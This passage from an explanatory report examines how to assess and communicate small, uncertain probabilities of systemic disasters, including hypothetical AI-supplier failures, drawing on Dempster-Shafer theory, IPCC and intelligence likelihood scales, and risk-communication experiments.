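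The terrorism exercise mainly required insurers to estimate the size of their losses. Estimating the damage from a bomb at a known address is much easier than estimating how often someone will set one off. The exercise therefore supports the part of the proposal that deals with costs, but provides little evidence that underwriters can judge frequencies.

The model also treats catastrophes as independent, although a newly discovered weakness could lead to several attacks in a row. Carpenter and colleagues say the model can be modified to allow for this. They warn that attackers might learn from published scenarios, and say the best test of their idea would be to try it. For now, their idea is a reasonable way to organise the search for overlooked events, but the claim that it corrects alarm is still a hypothesis.

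### Why a detailed scenario is not a forecast

ITU's *When digital systems fail* describes its three scenarios as "not exercises in forecasting" and their data and timelines as illustrative. Readers could easily mistake them for forecasts because they contain exact figures. For example, delays on mobile networks increase by 180 per cent on the third day of the heatwave. That figure helps readers picture the situation, but nobody measured or predicted it, and 100 or 300 per cent would have served the same purpose.

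Every added detail makes a scenario less likely to come true exactly as written, although vivid detail can make it feel more likely. ITU reports that estimates of the chance of a solar storm as strong as the one in 1859 occurring in the next decade range from under 2 per cent to about 12 per cent. Its scenario then adds a sequence of warnings, failures and decisions. If five such developments each had an even chance of following from the last, the whole sequence would be one thirty-second as likely as the storm itself, or about 0.06 to 0.4 per cent. The chance of serious disruption from such a storm would be much higher, because many other sequences of events could also cause it.

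A forecast should therefore cover a class of events, such as any solar storm that cuts power to a million people for a week, and give the probability that one will happen by a certain date. A scenario describes one event of that class in detail. Confusing the two produces misleading claims. ITU also cites a 2013 estimate that a storm like the one in 1859 would cost North America between $0.6 trillion and $2.6 trillion. A headline saying that North America "faces" such a loss would leave out that the estimate applies only if the storm happens.

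A scenario can be useful even if the event never happens, so the fair way to judge it is to check each causal link. In ITU's solar storm scenario, disruption lasts for months because a replacement for a large transformer takes 12 to 18 months to make and there is no strategic reserve. An electricity company can check the manufacturing time and the reserve without knowing when the next storm will come. In the heatwave scenario, the first power cuts last only 8 to 12 minutes and each operator's problems stay below its alarm threshold, so nobody notices that they are connected. A government can find out now whether its power, cloud and telephone companies would tell one another about minor faults on the same afternoon.

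## How can an assessment show how little is known?

A single probability combines the evidence that an event will happen, the evidence that it will not, and a guess about what the evidence leaves unsettled. An assessment can show how little is known by reporting these separately. Analysts do this with Belief and Plausibility, with ranges of probability, or with scales that rate confidence separately from likelihood.

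### A die with three hidden sides

Lohn, an analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses the example of a six-sided die. One side has a star, two are blank, and nobody has seen the other three. Someone could ask three questions about the next roll.

| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How strong is the evidence that a star will come up? (Belief) | 1/6, or 17% | One side definitely has a star |
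| How much room does the evidence leave for a star? (Plausibility) | 4/6, or 67% | Only two sides definitely have no star |
| What is the best estimate of the probability? | 1/3, or 33% | One of the three visible sides has a star |

The estimate of 1/3 assumes that stars are as common on the hidden sides as on the visible ones. Belief and Plausibility do not need that assumption. The gap between them, 3/6, is the share of sides that are hidden. If all three hidden sides turned out to be blank, the estimate, Belief and Plausibility would all be 1/6.

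Lohn writes such an assessment as a triplet, [C, N, I]. C is the certainty that the event will happen, N is the certainty that it will not, and I is ignorance. They add up to 1, so the die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Then

Belief = C, Plausibility = C + I, and probability = C/(C + N).

### Two meanings of 25 per cent

The triplets [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] both give a probability of 25 per cent. An expert with the first triplet claims to know everything relevant, as if the event were drawing one particular card from four at random. An expert with the second knows almost nothing, and the little evidence available is three to one against the event. Plausibility is 25 per cent in the first case and 99.7 per cent in the second. New evidence should hardly change the first expert's estimate, but it could move the second's to almost any value.

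Experts can therefore disagree about a probability while agreeing on the evidence for the event. In the forecasting project with sceptics and concerned participants, the sceptics put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.1 per cent and the concerned group put it at 25 per cent. Lohn points out that [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] and [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] would produce those figures, with the same Belief of 0.05 per cent. The groups would then be disagreeing about the evidence against a catastrophe. Lohn thinks their arguments suggest that their Beliefs differed too, but nobody asked the groups about this. Assessors can find out by asking experts two extra questions, one about the strength of the evidence for the event and one about the strength of the evidence against it.

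The formula for probability becomes unreliable when ignorance is large. An expert with a trace of evidence for an event and none against it, [0.001, 0, 0.999], would get a probability of 100 per cent. Another common convention splits the ignorance equally between the two outcomes, which gives this expert 50 per cent. It also changes the second expert's 25 per cent to 49.9 per cent, but leaves the well-informed expert's figure unchanged.

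### Combining two experts

Suppose expert A assigns 15 per cent of their belief to a catastrophe, expert B assigns 20 per cent, and both assign the rest to no catastrophe. Their triplets are then [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.20, 0.80, 0]. Dempster's rule, which comes from the same theory as Belief and Plausibility, multiplies each part of one triplet by each part of the other.

| | B: catastrophe (0.20) | B: no catastrophe (0.80) |
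|---|---|---|
| **A: catastrophe (0.15)** | 0.03 (agreement) | 0.12 (conflict) |
| **A: no catastrophe (0.85)** | 0.17 (conflict) | 0.68 (agreement) |

The conflict adds up to 0.29. Dempster's rule discards it and divides the rest by 1 − 0.29, or 0.71, so that the total is 1 again. Belief in a catastrophe is then 0.03/0.71, or 4.2 per cent. Yager's rule instead counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29], with a Belief of 3 per cent and a Plausibility of 32 per cent.

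The 4.2 per cent is lower than either expert's figure because Dempster's rule treats the experts' views as independent evidence against a catastrophe. If the experts have read the same articles, the rule counts the same evidence twice. In that case, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which works somewhat like an average.

Expert A's 15 per cent might also mean 15 per cent certainty of a catastrophe, with no evidence against one. Alternatively, an analyst may trust each expert only 30 per cent and assign the other 70 per cent to ignorance.

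| What the analyst assumes | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rest is certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| The rest is certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| The rest is certainty of no catastrophe, from shared evidence | Logarithmic pooling | 17% | 17% |
| The rest is ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 32% | 100% |
| Each expert is 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |

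The same two percentages can produce a Belief anywhere from 3 to 32 per cent, depending on the rule used to combine them. Lohn calls this variety of rules and results an important shortcoming. An analyst who publishes a combined figure should at least name the rule used and show each expert's triplet.

### Zadeh's two doctors

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh discussed his objection to Dempster's rule in *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (1986). In his example, as given in *Peeling algorithm on Zadeh's Example*, one doctor is 99 per cent sure that a patient has meningitis and puts the chance of a brain tumour at 1 per cent. Another is 99 per cent sure that the patient has concussion and also puts the chance of a tumour at 1 per cent.

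The tumour is the only diagnosis that both doctors consider possible. Each gives it a belief of 0.01, and the product is 0.0001. Dempster's rule discards the other 0.9999 as conflict and divides 0.0001 by the 0.0001 that remains. Belief in a tumour becomes 100 per cent, although both doctors thought it very improbable.

According to *Zadeh Example*, Rolf Haenni showed in 2005 that the result comes more from how Zadeh modelled the case than from Dempster's rule. Each doctor gave the other's diagnosis a probability of zero. If neither doctor can be wrong, a tumour is the only possibility left, and multiplying ordinary probabilities gives the same answer. If each doctor is instead 90 per cent reliable, with the remaining 10 per cent assigned to ignorance, the rule gives a Belief of about 47 per cent for meningitis, 47 per cent for concussion and 1 per cent for a tumour.

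That is a good defence of the rule, but it leaves the result dependent on a reliability figure that somebody has to choose. Experts on AI risk disagree almost as sharply as the doctors, and few have a track record that could be used to judge their reliability. When most of the total is conflict between experts, reporting their disagreement is more informative than combining their judgements.

### Could ordinary probability do the same job?

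Bayesian statisticians use probability to represent ignorance as well as randomness, so they doubt that a separate theory is necessary. *A Case of Combination of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Brodzik and Enders) describes a case in which Dempster's rule and the ordinary laws of probability give different results, which a Bayesian would count against the rule.

A Bayesian can give a distribution over several probabilities instead of just one. The die must have between one and four stars. If each hidden side has a 1 in 3 chance of a star, the chances of one, two, three and four stars are about 30, 44, 22 and 4 per cent. The average is two stars, which gives the familiar estimate of 1/3, but the spread shows that nobody knows the true number of stars.

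A distribution also shows how much an estimate should change with new evidence. Suppose two analysts both estimate 25 per cent, but one estimate carries as much weight as 4 past trials and the other as much as 1,000. If the event happens in the next trial, the first estimate rises to 40 per cent and the second to 25.1 per cent. Ordinary probability can therefore distinguish an estimate based on little evidence from the same estimate based on a lot.

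Lohn objects that an analyst has to choose the shape of the distribution, usually without good grounds. If each hidden side is given an even chance of being a star instead of 1 in 3, the estimate for the die rises from 33 to 42 per cent, although nobody has learned anything new about the die. Belief and Plausibility leave the hidden sides unassigned. But experts still have to put numbers on the strength of their evidence, which they have practised less than estimating probabilities. Lohn accepts that the results may be no more accurate, and recommends the method mainly for thinking and communicating clearly.

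A plain range is simpler than either. For the die, "between 17 and 67 per cent" gives the same information as Belief and Plausibility without new terms. The author has to explain whether the ends are firm limits, a 95 per cent interval or the lowest and highest expert opinions. Belief and Plausibility do not always form such a range, however. When experts said 15 and 20 per cent, Dempster's rule put both measures at 4.2 per cent. For a single claim about a payment system or a power grid, a range with a sentence on the evidence at each end seems enough. The main thing to keep from Lohn's method is asking separately for the evidence against an event.

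### Likelihood and confidence in climate science and intelligence

Two organisations have spent years trying to express likelihood and confidence separately in words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate research for governments. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets rules for US intelligence analysts in its directive ICD 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). Each has seven main terms for likelihood.

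| IPCC term | Probability | ICD 203 term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

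Probability words mean different things on different scales. An event with a probability of 40 per cent is "unlikely" under ICD 203, the US intelligence standard, but "about as likely as not" in an IPCC report. Neither scale suits very rare events, because the IPCC's lowest term covers both 1 in 200 and 1 in a million, and ICD 203 has no term for anything below 1 per cent. An assessor of systemic risks should therefore give numbers for small probabilities, with or without words.

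The IPCC rates confidence on five levels, from very low to very high. *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a book edited by Kari De Pryck and Mike Hulme, describes the procedure. IPCC authors first judge the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence, and how far experts agree. From these judgements they choose a confidence level, and they add a likelihood term if they can support a numerical estimate. Confidence can be fairly high even with limited evidence, if the available studies mostly agree.

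This system has had trouble with improbable disasters. The IPCC's 2007 assessment left rapid ice flow from the polar ice sheets out of its sea-level projections, and noted the omission. A sea wall built for the middle of the projected range could be far too low for the top of it. Guidance from 2010 urged authors to report the extremes as well, and an outline of the next assessment (IPCC, 2026) includes a chapter that covers abrupt changes and low-likelihood, high-impact events. An AI assessment would make a similar omission if it left out shared suppliers because nobody could calculate their effect.

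Users have also found the wording confusing. *Confident, likely, or both* (Janzwood, 2020) notes criticism that authors applied the scales inconsistently and that the differences between the scales remained unclear. Future Earth's *Medium confusion* says that "high confidence" after a general statement seems to mean little more than "we think that". Readers also attach their own numbers to the likelihood terms.

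Precise terms can also help people who want to delay a conclusion. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries sentence by sentence. In 2021, Saudi Arabia's delegation objected to calling one cause of warming "dominant" because the word was not on the IPCC's scales, and the text kept "main". Germany's delegation pressed for stronger wording, asking why authors had called a finding "virtually certain" instead of stating it as a fact.

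Under ICD 203, confidence can depend on the quantity and quality of sources, the logic of the argument and the analyst's understanding of the topic. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, so that readers don't confuse the two. They should also state the assumptions behind a judgement and, where appropriate, the signs that would change it.

The National Intelligence University (2024), using information up to April 2019, found that the separation had not worked well. The directive never defined high, moderate and low confidence, so agencies used different criteria, and analysts seemed to choose "moderate" for most reports. The university proposed clearer guidance, a more rigorous concept of confidence or a replacement for it, and considered doing nothing. According to *IC Analytic Standards*, ODNI approved a revision of the directive in June 2023.

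Even with better definitions, likelihood and confidence may be hard to separate, because they depend on much of the same evidence. The university gives the example of an analyst who says that one country will almost certainly invade another tomorrow, then expresses low confidence in that judgement. It calls this nonsensical, because such weak evidence can't justify near certainty.

Ord and colleagues showed that a tiny probability estimate is only as reliable as the argument behind it. When an assessment rates an event "very unlikely, with low confidence", readers should therefore ask how high the probability could be.

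### How the main AI reports grade their evidence

In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe their evidence in ordinary words, without a fixed scale. They call it "uneven". They consider it robust for harms such as AI-generated media and cybersecurity weaknesses, but rely more on modelling, laboratory studies and theory for risks from future capabilities. They also list gaps in the evidence and include forecasts and scenarios.

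This tells readers what kind of evidence supports a risk, which a label such as "medium confidence" would not. But it makes risks hard to compare. For example, Bengio and colleagues say AI progress could plausibly slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically by 2030, but they do not rank these possibilities in their summary. Their chapter on systemic risks covers jobs and human autonomy, so it does not grade the evidence on failures of payment or power systems.

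The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) warns in its summary that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods of managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". "May" is compatible with any probability above zero. Rating the evidence and agreement for each main finding, as the IPCC does, would fit well with the panel's mandate to document both consensus and disagreement. The panel could do this in its next annual report, which is due to inform a conference in May 2027.

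### One claim, assessed in several ways

An assessment might examine the claim that, within five years, the failure of an AI supplier shared by several banks will stop more than half of a country's payments for at least a day. For the claim to be true, the supplier has to fail for a day or more, and the banks have to be unable to keep most payments moving without it. All the inputs below are invented.

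An assessor might choose [0.1, 0.6, 0.3] for the supplier's failure. Failures at large technology companies can last about a day, as Microsoft's email outage did, but most suppliers recover sooner. Nobody has tested whether the banks could cope, so the triplet for the banks failing to cope is [0.05, 0.05, 0.9].

If the evidence about the two steps is independent, the assessor can multiply the two Beliefs together and the two Plausibilities together. Belief in the whole claim is 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5 per cent, and its Plausibility is 0.4 × 0.95, or 38 per cent. A drill in which the banks work without the supplier for a day would change these figures.

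| Evidence about the banks | Triplet for their failure to cope | Belief in the claim | Plausibility of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drill | [0.05, 0.05, 0.90] | 0.5% | 38% |
| The drill succeeds | [0.01, 0.85, 0.14] | 0.1% | 6% |
| The drill fails | [0.80, 0.05, 0.15] | 8% | 38% |

Turning the result into a single probability would be a mistake, because the order of the calculation alone can change the figure ninefold. Before the drill, Lohn's formula gives 0.8 per cent if the assessor applies it to the whole claim, but 7 per cent if they apply it to each step and multiply the results.

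Before the drill, the assessed probability ranges from 0.5 to 38 per cent. A US intelligence analyst could call the event "unlikely" at most, then explain in a separate sentence that confidence is low because nobody has tested the banks. The range extends beyond "unlikely" on the IPCC's scale, so authors might give only a level of confidence. A successful drill would justify "very unlikely" on that scale. After a failed drill, the intelligence analyst would still use "unlikely" at most, even though Belief had risen sixteenfold, so the analyst would need to report the new evidence as well as the term.

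## How do people understand words, numbers and stories about rare disasters?

Readers usually take a term such as "very unlikely" to mean a higher probability than the writer intended. A detailed story can make a disaster seem more probable than a plain description of the same kind of event does. People may also pay little attention to the odds when an outcome frightens them. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on climate, medicine and official statistics, so applying it to AI requires some caution.

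People may understand a message without acting on it, or act on it after misunderstanding it. *Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature*, a guide for people working on existential risk, treats understanding and changes in behaviour as separate aims, but most experiments measure only one of them.

### What "very unlikely" means to readers

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, showed 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 climate report and asked what probability the IPCC authors had in mind. Some volunteers saw only the sentences, and some could also open the IPCC's table defining its probability terms whenever they liked. The rest saw a numerical range next to each term, either the IPCC's own or a narrower one.

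| Term | IPCC's meaning | Median answer without a range in the sentence | Median answer with a range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the sentence gave no numerical range, 53 per cent of the answers fell outside the IPCC's definitions, even though about half of these volunteers could look them up. Including a range reduced this to 41 per cent, but the median answer for "very unlikely" was still 17 per cent among people who had just read a figure of 10 per cent or less.

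Budescu and colleagues reworded some of the IPCC's statements to get enough examples of each term, and awkward wording might explain some of the confusion. One reworded statement said it was very unlikely that heat waves "will not continue" to become more frequent. However, answers did not differ systematically between sentences that used the same term. Budescu (2016) reports that in later studies, too, every sample of the public placed the terms closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended.

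This error leads people to underestimate the risk of common hazards and overestimate the risk of rare ones. If an assessor describes a payment outage with a probability of 1 in 1,000 as "very unlikely", a reader who takes the term to mean 33 per cent overestimates the risk 330-fold. The experiment did not test the IPCC's term for probabilities below 1 per cent, so it cannot show whether a stronger phrase would solve the problem.

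When readers saw a narrower range beside "very unlikely", the span of probabilities they considered possible shrank from 20 to 12 percentage points. Budescu and colleagues therefore recommend printing a range with every probability term and making it as narrow as the evidence allows. They also recommend defining the event as precisely as possible.

An organisation that copies another's probability terms still needs to test them on readers. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) point out in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* that official lists of these terms vary greatly and that researchers have tested only a few.

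### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Officials sometimes leave out uncertainty for fear of looking incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments, with 4,249 people, that tested whether this fear is justified. Some participants read a single figure, such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. Others also read a range, or a sentence saying that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

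The table gives the combined effects in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Compared with the figure alone | With a range | With a sentence admitting uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the people who produced it | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.21 |

The same researchers then tested a range in a real BBC News article, with 1,531 readers. Some read that unemployment had risen to 3.9 per cent, and others saw the same figure followed by "between 3.7% and 4.1%". The range made the figure seem slightly less certain but had no detectable effect on trust in the number or the statisticians. Adding only the word "estimated" made no detectable difference, so that word alone probably won't convey uncertainty to readers.

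A small loss of trust in a number is not necessarily bad. Van der Bles and colleagues observe that someone who had never considered that an unemployment figure might be wrong has good reason to trust it a little less after seeing the range.

Those figures described the present, but an assessment of AI risk concerns the future. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) also tested forecasts in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. In May 2020 they told some of their 2,309 British participants to expect about 591 COVID-19 deaths a day in the coming week. Adding the range, 371 to 1,081, did not significantly reduce trust in the number or its source. Across the forecasts and similar figures for the previous week, a warning that the number was uncertain, without a range, lowered trust in the number by a quarter of a standard deviation. In another study,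 of 10,519 people in 12 countries, a range also reduced trust less than a warning without one.

An AI assessment should probably give a range and not just say that "considerable uncertainty remains". But the top of the COVID-19 range was only about three times the bottom. For the invented failure of AI in banking, the top was 10,000 times the bottom, and readers might well conclude from such a wide range that the experts know nothing. Participants in these experiments were also judging official statistics, most of which come from surveys or records and not from a few experts' judgement.

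Earlier studies of environmental health risks, which are closer to AI risks in this respect, had more mixed results. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, 25 to 49 per cent of participants saw a range as a sign of honesty and competence, but 8 to 20 per cent saw it as the opposite.

### "1 in 1,000" or "0.1 per cent"?

People can respond differently to the same probability when it is written as a frequency rather than a percentage. In a study by Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), mental health professionals decided whether to discharge a patient from hospital. When they read that 20 of every 100 similar patients would commit a violent act, 41 per cent refused. When they read that such patients had a 20 per cent chance of committing one, 21 per cent refused. One explanation is that "20 of every 100" made them picture violent people. An AI warning that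 uses the phrase "1 country in 1,000" might make readers picture that country in the same way, though nobody can infer the size of the effect from a study about discharging psychiatric patients.

People can also easily misjudge which of two risks is larger when both are written as "1 in X", because a larger X means a smaller risk. Grimes and Snively (1999) asked women at a clinic to compare two risks. When the risks were written as 2.6 and 8.9 per 1,000, 73 per cent correctly chose the larger one, compared with 56 per cent when they were written as "1 in 384" and "1 in 112".

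Probabilities are easier to compare when they share a denominator. If a cloud failure has a probability of 1 in 250 and an AI vendor's failure 1 in 1,000, a table should list them as 4 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000. Different denominators can mislead people even when the probabilities are large. In an experiment by Yamagishi (1997), people rated a disease that kills 1,286 of every 10,000 people as more dangerous than one that kills 24.14 of every 100, although the second is almost twice as deadly.

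The period over which a risk is stated also affects how people respond to it. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978) told some people the risk of a serious car accident on a single trip, which is tiny, and told others the risk over a lifetime of driving. In the first group, 10 per cent said they would use seat belts more, compared with 39 per cent in the second. Similarly, an outage with a probability of 1 in 1,000 a year has about a 3 per cent chance of happening within 30 years. Both figures are accurate if the annual risk stays the same, which is doubtful for a technology that changes as fast as AI. Giving both helps readers see that they describe the same risk.

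Writers often compare an unfamiliar risk with a familiar one, such as lightning or driving. There is less evidence that this helps readers than its popularity suggests. Roth, Morgan and colleagues (1990) tested a manual that advised chemical plant managers on which risk comparisons the public would find most acceptable, and found that people's ratings did not match the manual's ranking. Comparing AI risks with driving can also mix different kinds of harm, since road accidents kill a few people at a time and a payment failure can affect many people at once. It may also put a guess about AI beside a figure based on counted accidents. Comparing an outage caused by AI with an earlier outage of the same service, such as the 2022 Rogers network outage, at least keeps the kind of harm the same.

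### Why a detailed disaster seems more probable

As with ITU's solar storm, adding detail to a scenario cannot make it more probable. Tversky and Kahneman found that people's estimates often break this rule, an error known as the conjunction fallacy (*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, 1983). In 1982 they asked 245 Canadian students and 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts, about events that might happen in 1983. Half of each group estimated the probability of an event, and the other half estimated the probability of both that event and a possible cause.

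| Who estimated | Event | Event alone | With a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | 2.2% | 3.1% (California earthquake) |
| Forecasters | The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | 0.14% | 0.47% (Soviet invasion of Poland) |
| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | 0.36% (sharp rise in oil prices) |

A hypothetical AI outage illustrates the mistake. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that more than half of a country's payments will stop for a day next year. One possible cause is a faulty update to an AI model that checks payments for fraud. If the chance of such an update is 0.5 per cent, and one in five would stop the payments, the probability of an outage from this cause is 0.1 per cent. If one in ten of those outages would happen during a heatwave, when many staff are away, the probability of the whole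 story is 0.01 per cent, a hundredth of the probability of an outage from any cause.

The story may still seem more likely, because each part explains the next. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how probable an effect is once its cause has happened, and that this higher figure raises their estimate of the chance that both happen. In the example, a reader would think of the one-in-five chance that a faulty update stops payments and give too little weight to how rare such updates are.

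No forecaster estimated both versions, so none contradicted themselves. Those who read about an invasion may have learned of a danger that the others had overlooked, in which case the others' estimates for the broad event were too low. A scenario can therefore improve a forecast by reminding people of a possible cause. Carpenter and colleagues hope their invented catastrophes will do this.

People can judge a more detailed description more likely even when they compare it directly with a simpler one, and overlooked causes cannot explain this. Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken woman who had cared deeply about social justice as a student. Of 142 students, 85 per cent thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. They may have taken "bank teller" to mean one who was not a feminist, but 57 per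 cent of another group still made the mistake when the option read "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". The mistake was less common, at 36 per cent, among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses.

Asking about numbers of cases also helps. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65 per cent of participants gave the second group the higher figure. When participants were asked how many of 100 men belonged to each group, only 25 per cent did. An assessor could ask how many of 10,000 years like the next one would include a payment outage, then how many of those outages would begin with a faulty update in a heatwave. With the invented figures, the answers are 100 and 1.

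None of these experiments involved AI, but the mistake appeared with floods, diplomacy, oil and medicine, and among professionals as well as students. AI scenarios are usually chains of plausible causes, so there is little reason to expect readers to judge them better.

### When the outcome is frightening

Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, argue that people are less sensitive to probability when an outcome stirs their emotions. In one experiment, students said how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20 or of getting a painful but not dangerous electric shock.

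| Chance of the bad outcome | To avoid losing $20 | To avoid the shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 | $7 |
| 99% | $18 | $10 |

When the probability rose 99-fold, the median payment rose 18-fold for the money but only 1.4-fold for the shock. Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues distinguish the emotion people expect to feel if something happens from the dread they feel while deciding. That dread may explain the difference, because imagining a shock can be unpleasant however improbable it is.

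Building on such results, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Probability Neglect* (2002) that when strong emotions are involved, people focus on the worst case and largely ignore its probability, which can lead governments to spend heavily on vivid but remote dangers. He asked law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk of either 1 in a million or 1 in 100,000. With a plain description of the disease, the median answer rose from $25 for the smaller risk to $100 for the larger. With a gruesome description, it was $100 for both.

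One reason for caution is that the students in both studies were only imagining what they would pay. *A shocking experiment* (2007) gave people choices between lotteries with real electric shocks, and found that they distorted probabilities about as much as people in earlier studies of monetary losses. That suggests a general difficulty with probabilities rather than a special effect of emotion. However, differences in method between this study and the earlier ones could hide such an effect.

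Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) argued in *Fear of Democracy* that the dangers people fear depend on their cultural values, and that Sunstein was wrong to treat public fears mainly as errors for experts to correct. Someone who dislikes depending on a few large technology companies might support a backup payment system even if they fully accept that an outage is improbable.

The findings give people who write about AI risks a reason to check whether vivid details change readers' sense of the odds. A writer could describe a payment outage plainly to one group, describe a family unable to buy medicine during the outage to another, and vary the stated probability within each group from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. If support for a backup payment system fell with the probability only in the first group, the family's story would be making readers ignore the odds.

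### Do warnings about AI catastrophe distract people?

Some critics fear that warnings about existential risks from AI draw attention away from harms it already causes, such as discrimination. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*. In three experiments with 10,800 people in total, participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. Headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Participants were much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they read.

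This is strong evidence against the idea that individual readers have a fixed supply of worry, but weaker evidence about newspapers and parliaments, which have limited space and time. A committee that devotes its only hearing of the year to extinction cannot use it to examine payment systems, however worried its members are about both.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) examined which warnings would move people to act. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans each answered 15 questions. Every question showed four of 18 short messages, and people chose the ones that would make them most and least likely to do something such as sign a petition. The messages covered six themes. Those about jobs ranked first on average, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk ranked last. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most groups,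 but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

The method measures which messages people prefer, but not whether any of them would sign a petition. Even the winning theme has a weakness. People in focus groups cared about their jobs but seldom connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Each theme also had only three messages, so one bad message can lower the theme's average. The mental health theme scored poorly largely because of a single line about an AI therapist. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the failure of existential messages to people's reluctance to think about death, but they acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for this in the case of AI.

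None of the six themes covered the failure of an essential service. A day without card payments is easier to imagine than extinction, so a warning about it might do better, but that is a guess. The study also did not test whether people understood the risks. A message claiming that AI will destroy half of all jobs next year might do well in such a study and still leave its readers badly misinformed. Readers of a careful table of probabilities might learn how likely an outage is but soon forget it.

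A government that wants households to keep some cash for a payment outage would therefore have to test its leaflet twice. It could ask readers how likely they think an outage is, then check a month later how many have put cash aside. If most have done so but believe an outage is almost certain, the leaflet has persuaded them to prepare without giving them an accurate idea of the risk.

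## Does a small and uncertain probability justify action?

A small and uncertain probability can justify a precaution if the possible loss is large and the precaution is cheap enough. An analyst can make that case without exaggerating the probability by calculating the lowest probability at which the precaution pays for itself, then checking whether the evidence puts the real probability above it.

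Suppose the failure of a shared AI supplier would cost a country £100 billion, and the evidence only places its annual probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. The expected loss is then between £10 million and £1 billion a year. A measure that halves the loss is worth between £5 million and £500 million a year. It pays for itself if the probability is higher than

annual cost / (loss × share of the loss prevented).

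| Annual cost | Lowest probability at which it pays | Result |
|---|---|---|
| £2 million | 1 in 25,000 | Pays at every probability in the range |
| £50 million | 1 in 1,000 | Pays only in the upper part of the range |
| £600 million | 1 in 83 | Never pays |

Someone who wants the £2 million measure does not need to claim that the probability is 1 in 100. That claim would also justify spending £400 million a year, which would be far too much if the true figure were 1 in 10,000. The measure's effectiveness matters as much as the probability. If the £2 million measure prevented only 1 per cent of the loss, it would be worth its cost only if the probability were above 1 in 500.

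Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, calls this breakeven analysis. In one of his examples, a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. The rule is worth adopting even if nobody can say where in that range the benefits will fall. But breakeven analysis cannot settle whether the £50 million measure is justified.

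### Can the worst cases dominate the calculation?

A 1 in 1,000 chance of losing £100 billion has the same expected value as a certain loss of £100 million. A government could reasonably pay more than £100 million to avoid that chance, because a loss large enough to stop wages and close businesses may do far more than a thousand times the harm of a £100 million loss. People buy insurance for the same reason, even though premiums exceed the average payout.

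The largest losses can also dominate the total expected loss if their probabilities fall slowly as the losses grow, a pattern called a fat tail. Suppose one loss is ten times larger than another. If it is 100 times less likely, it adds a tenth as much to the expected loss, but if it is only 5 times less likely, it adds twice as much.

| Loss | Expected loss if 100 times less likely at each step | Expected loss if 5 times less likely at each step |
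|---|---|---|
| £100 billion (1 in 1,000 a year) | £100 million | £100 million |
| £1 trillion | £10 million | £200 million |
| £10 trillion | £1 million | £400 million |

In the middle column, the total never exceeds about £111 million, however many larger losses the analyst adds. In the last column, each larger loss adds more than the one before, so the total depends on the largest loss the analyst includes.

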